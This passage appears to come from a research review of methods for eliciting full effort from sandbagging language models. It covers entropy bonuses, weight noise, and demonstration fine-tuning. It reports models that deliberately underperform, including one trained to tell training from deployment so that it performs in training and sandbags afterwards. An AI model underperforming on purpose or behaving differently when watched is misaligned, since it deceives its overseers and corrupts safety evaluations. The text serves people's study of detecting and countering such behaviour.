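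Researchers have tested entropy bonuses more, though mainly on honest models. When Qu and colleagues added one on hard mathematics problems, the model's output became uncontrollably random early in training and never recovered. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) attributes the poor record of such bonuses to the huge number of possible responses and the scarcity of good ones. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) describes the bonus as hard to tune because a small one barely widens the search, while a large one can push the model towards choosing tokens uniformly at random.

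The bonus does more damage when answers are longer. *TRE* (2026) reports that a very mild bonus helped when answers were limited to 32 tokens but not when the limit was 512. If a bonus adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a nonsensical token at each position, 97 per cent of 32-token answers contain none, but only 60 per cent of 512-token answers do. Restricting the bonus to a smaller set of tokens, as *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* proposes, reduces the damage. But a set containing only the more likely tokens may exclude the one that begins an honest attempt.

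Researchers have added random noise to the weights of sandbagging models, mostly to detect them. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that small amounts of noise raised the scores of both prompted and password-locked sandbaggers. Depending on the model, 61 to 100 per cent of single noise draws gave a prompted sandbagger a larger relative gain than any draw gave the same model when it was trying.

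The effect was much weaker on Cedar and Oak. Taylor and colleagues found that the best score at any noise level was on average 9 per cent above the noise-free score on tasks where the models sandbagged, and 4 per cent above it on tasks where the models did not. The gains varied so much that the researchers judged the method unreliable. Noise had typically doubled the scores of models that were merely prompted to sandbag.

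In these experiments, as in Jang and colleagues' noise test, the researchers added noise and measured the model without training it further. To help reinforcement learning, a developer would draw samples from noisy copies of the model and update the original on the good ones. Even if the noise made full-effort samples far more common, the standard correction for sampling from a different policy would cancel the gain, as it does for a higher temperature. Both Redwood Research posts report that early attempts to use noise against exploration hacking did not help, but describe the idea as worth pursuing.

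### When nobody can demonstrate the task

The main objection to relying on demonstrations is that they may not exist for the tasks that matter most. Shlegeris and Stastny state that a model fine-tuned on good examples is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the examples or as well as it can imitate them, whichever is lower. A model that plays like a grandmaster after training on a grandmaster's games may still be hiding superhuman ability.

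A model may also do a task best in a way that no person would. For example, a model that fails to imitate a human hacker might still be able to break into the same computer by its own method. Reasoning models produce such long reasoning that having people write examples is too expensive. The LessWrong post *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* adds that future models may use English in idiosyncratic ways or reason without text, which would rule out ordinary imitation.

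Demonstrations could also teach a model to try only where it expects demonstrations. The model may recognise text that it did not write, or work that is clearly below its own standard. Shlegeris and Stastny describe how it might then learn to treat such tasks as exceptions and keep sandbagging elsewhere. But they note that the model has no simple way to memorise which inputs the developer used and would have to make the distinction reliably within the computation for a single token.

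One reply to the objection is that the examples may not have to be very good. Greenblatt's notes describe having people who cannot write a whole solution fix individual steps in the model's work or grade its subtasks. Shlegeris and Stastny suggest training the sandbagger to imitate the best of several answers from a weaker but trusted model. If this gets the sandbagger to try even slightly better approaches, reinforcement learning can reward those and lead it to try others.

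Ryd and colleagues' mathematics results support this reply. Imitating Llama 3.1-8B, a far weaker model, recovered only 40 per cent of the sandbagger's performance, but reinforcement learning then raised this to 88 per cent. Imitating the poor examples evidently restarted enough exploration for reinforcement learning to go far beyond them. The tasks were short and each had a single answer, so the result may not extend to long projects where a model has many chances to go subtly wrong.

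The procedure's success also depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When Ryd and colleagues trained the sandbagger to recognise the difference, the same procedure recovered only 36 per cent of its performance in mathematics and 60 per cent, rather than 99 per cent, on science questions, according to The Decoder. In some runs, imitation reduced the sandbagging and reinforcement learning then brought part of it back. The model had learned to answer correctly during training, where correct answers earned reward, while keeping its ability to sandbag in deployment.
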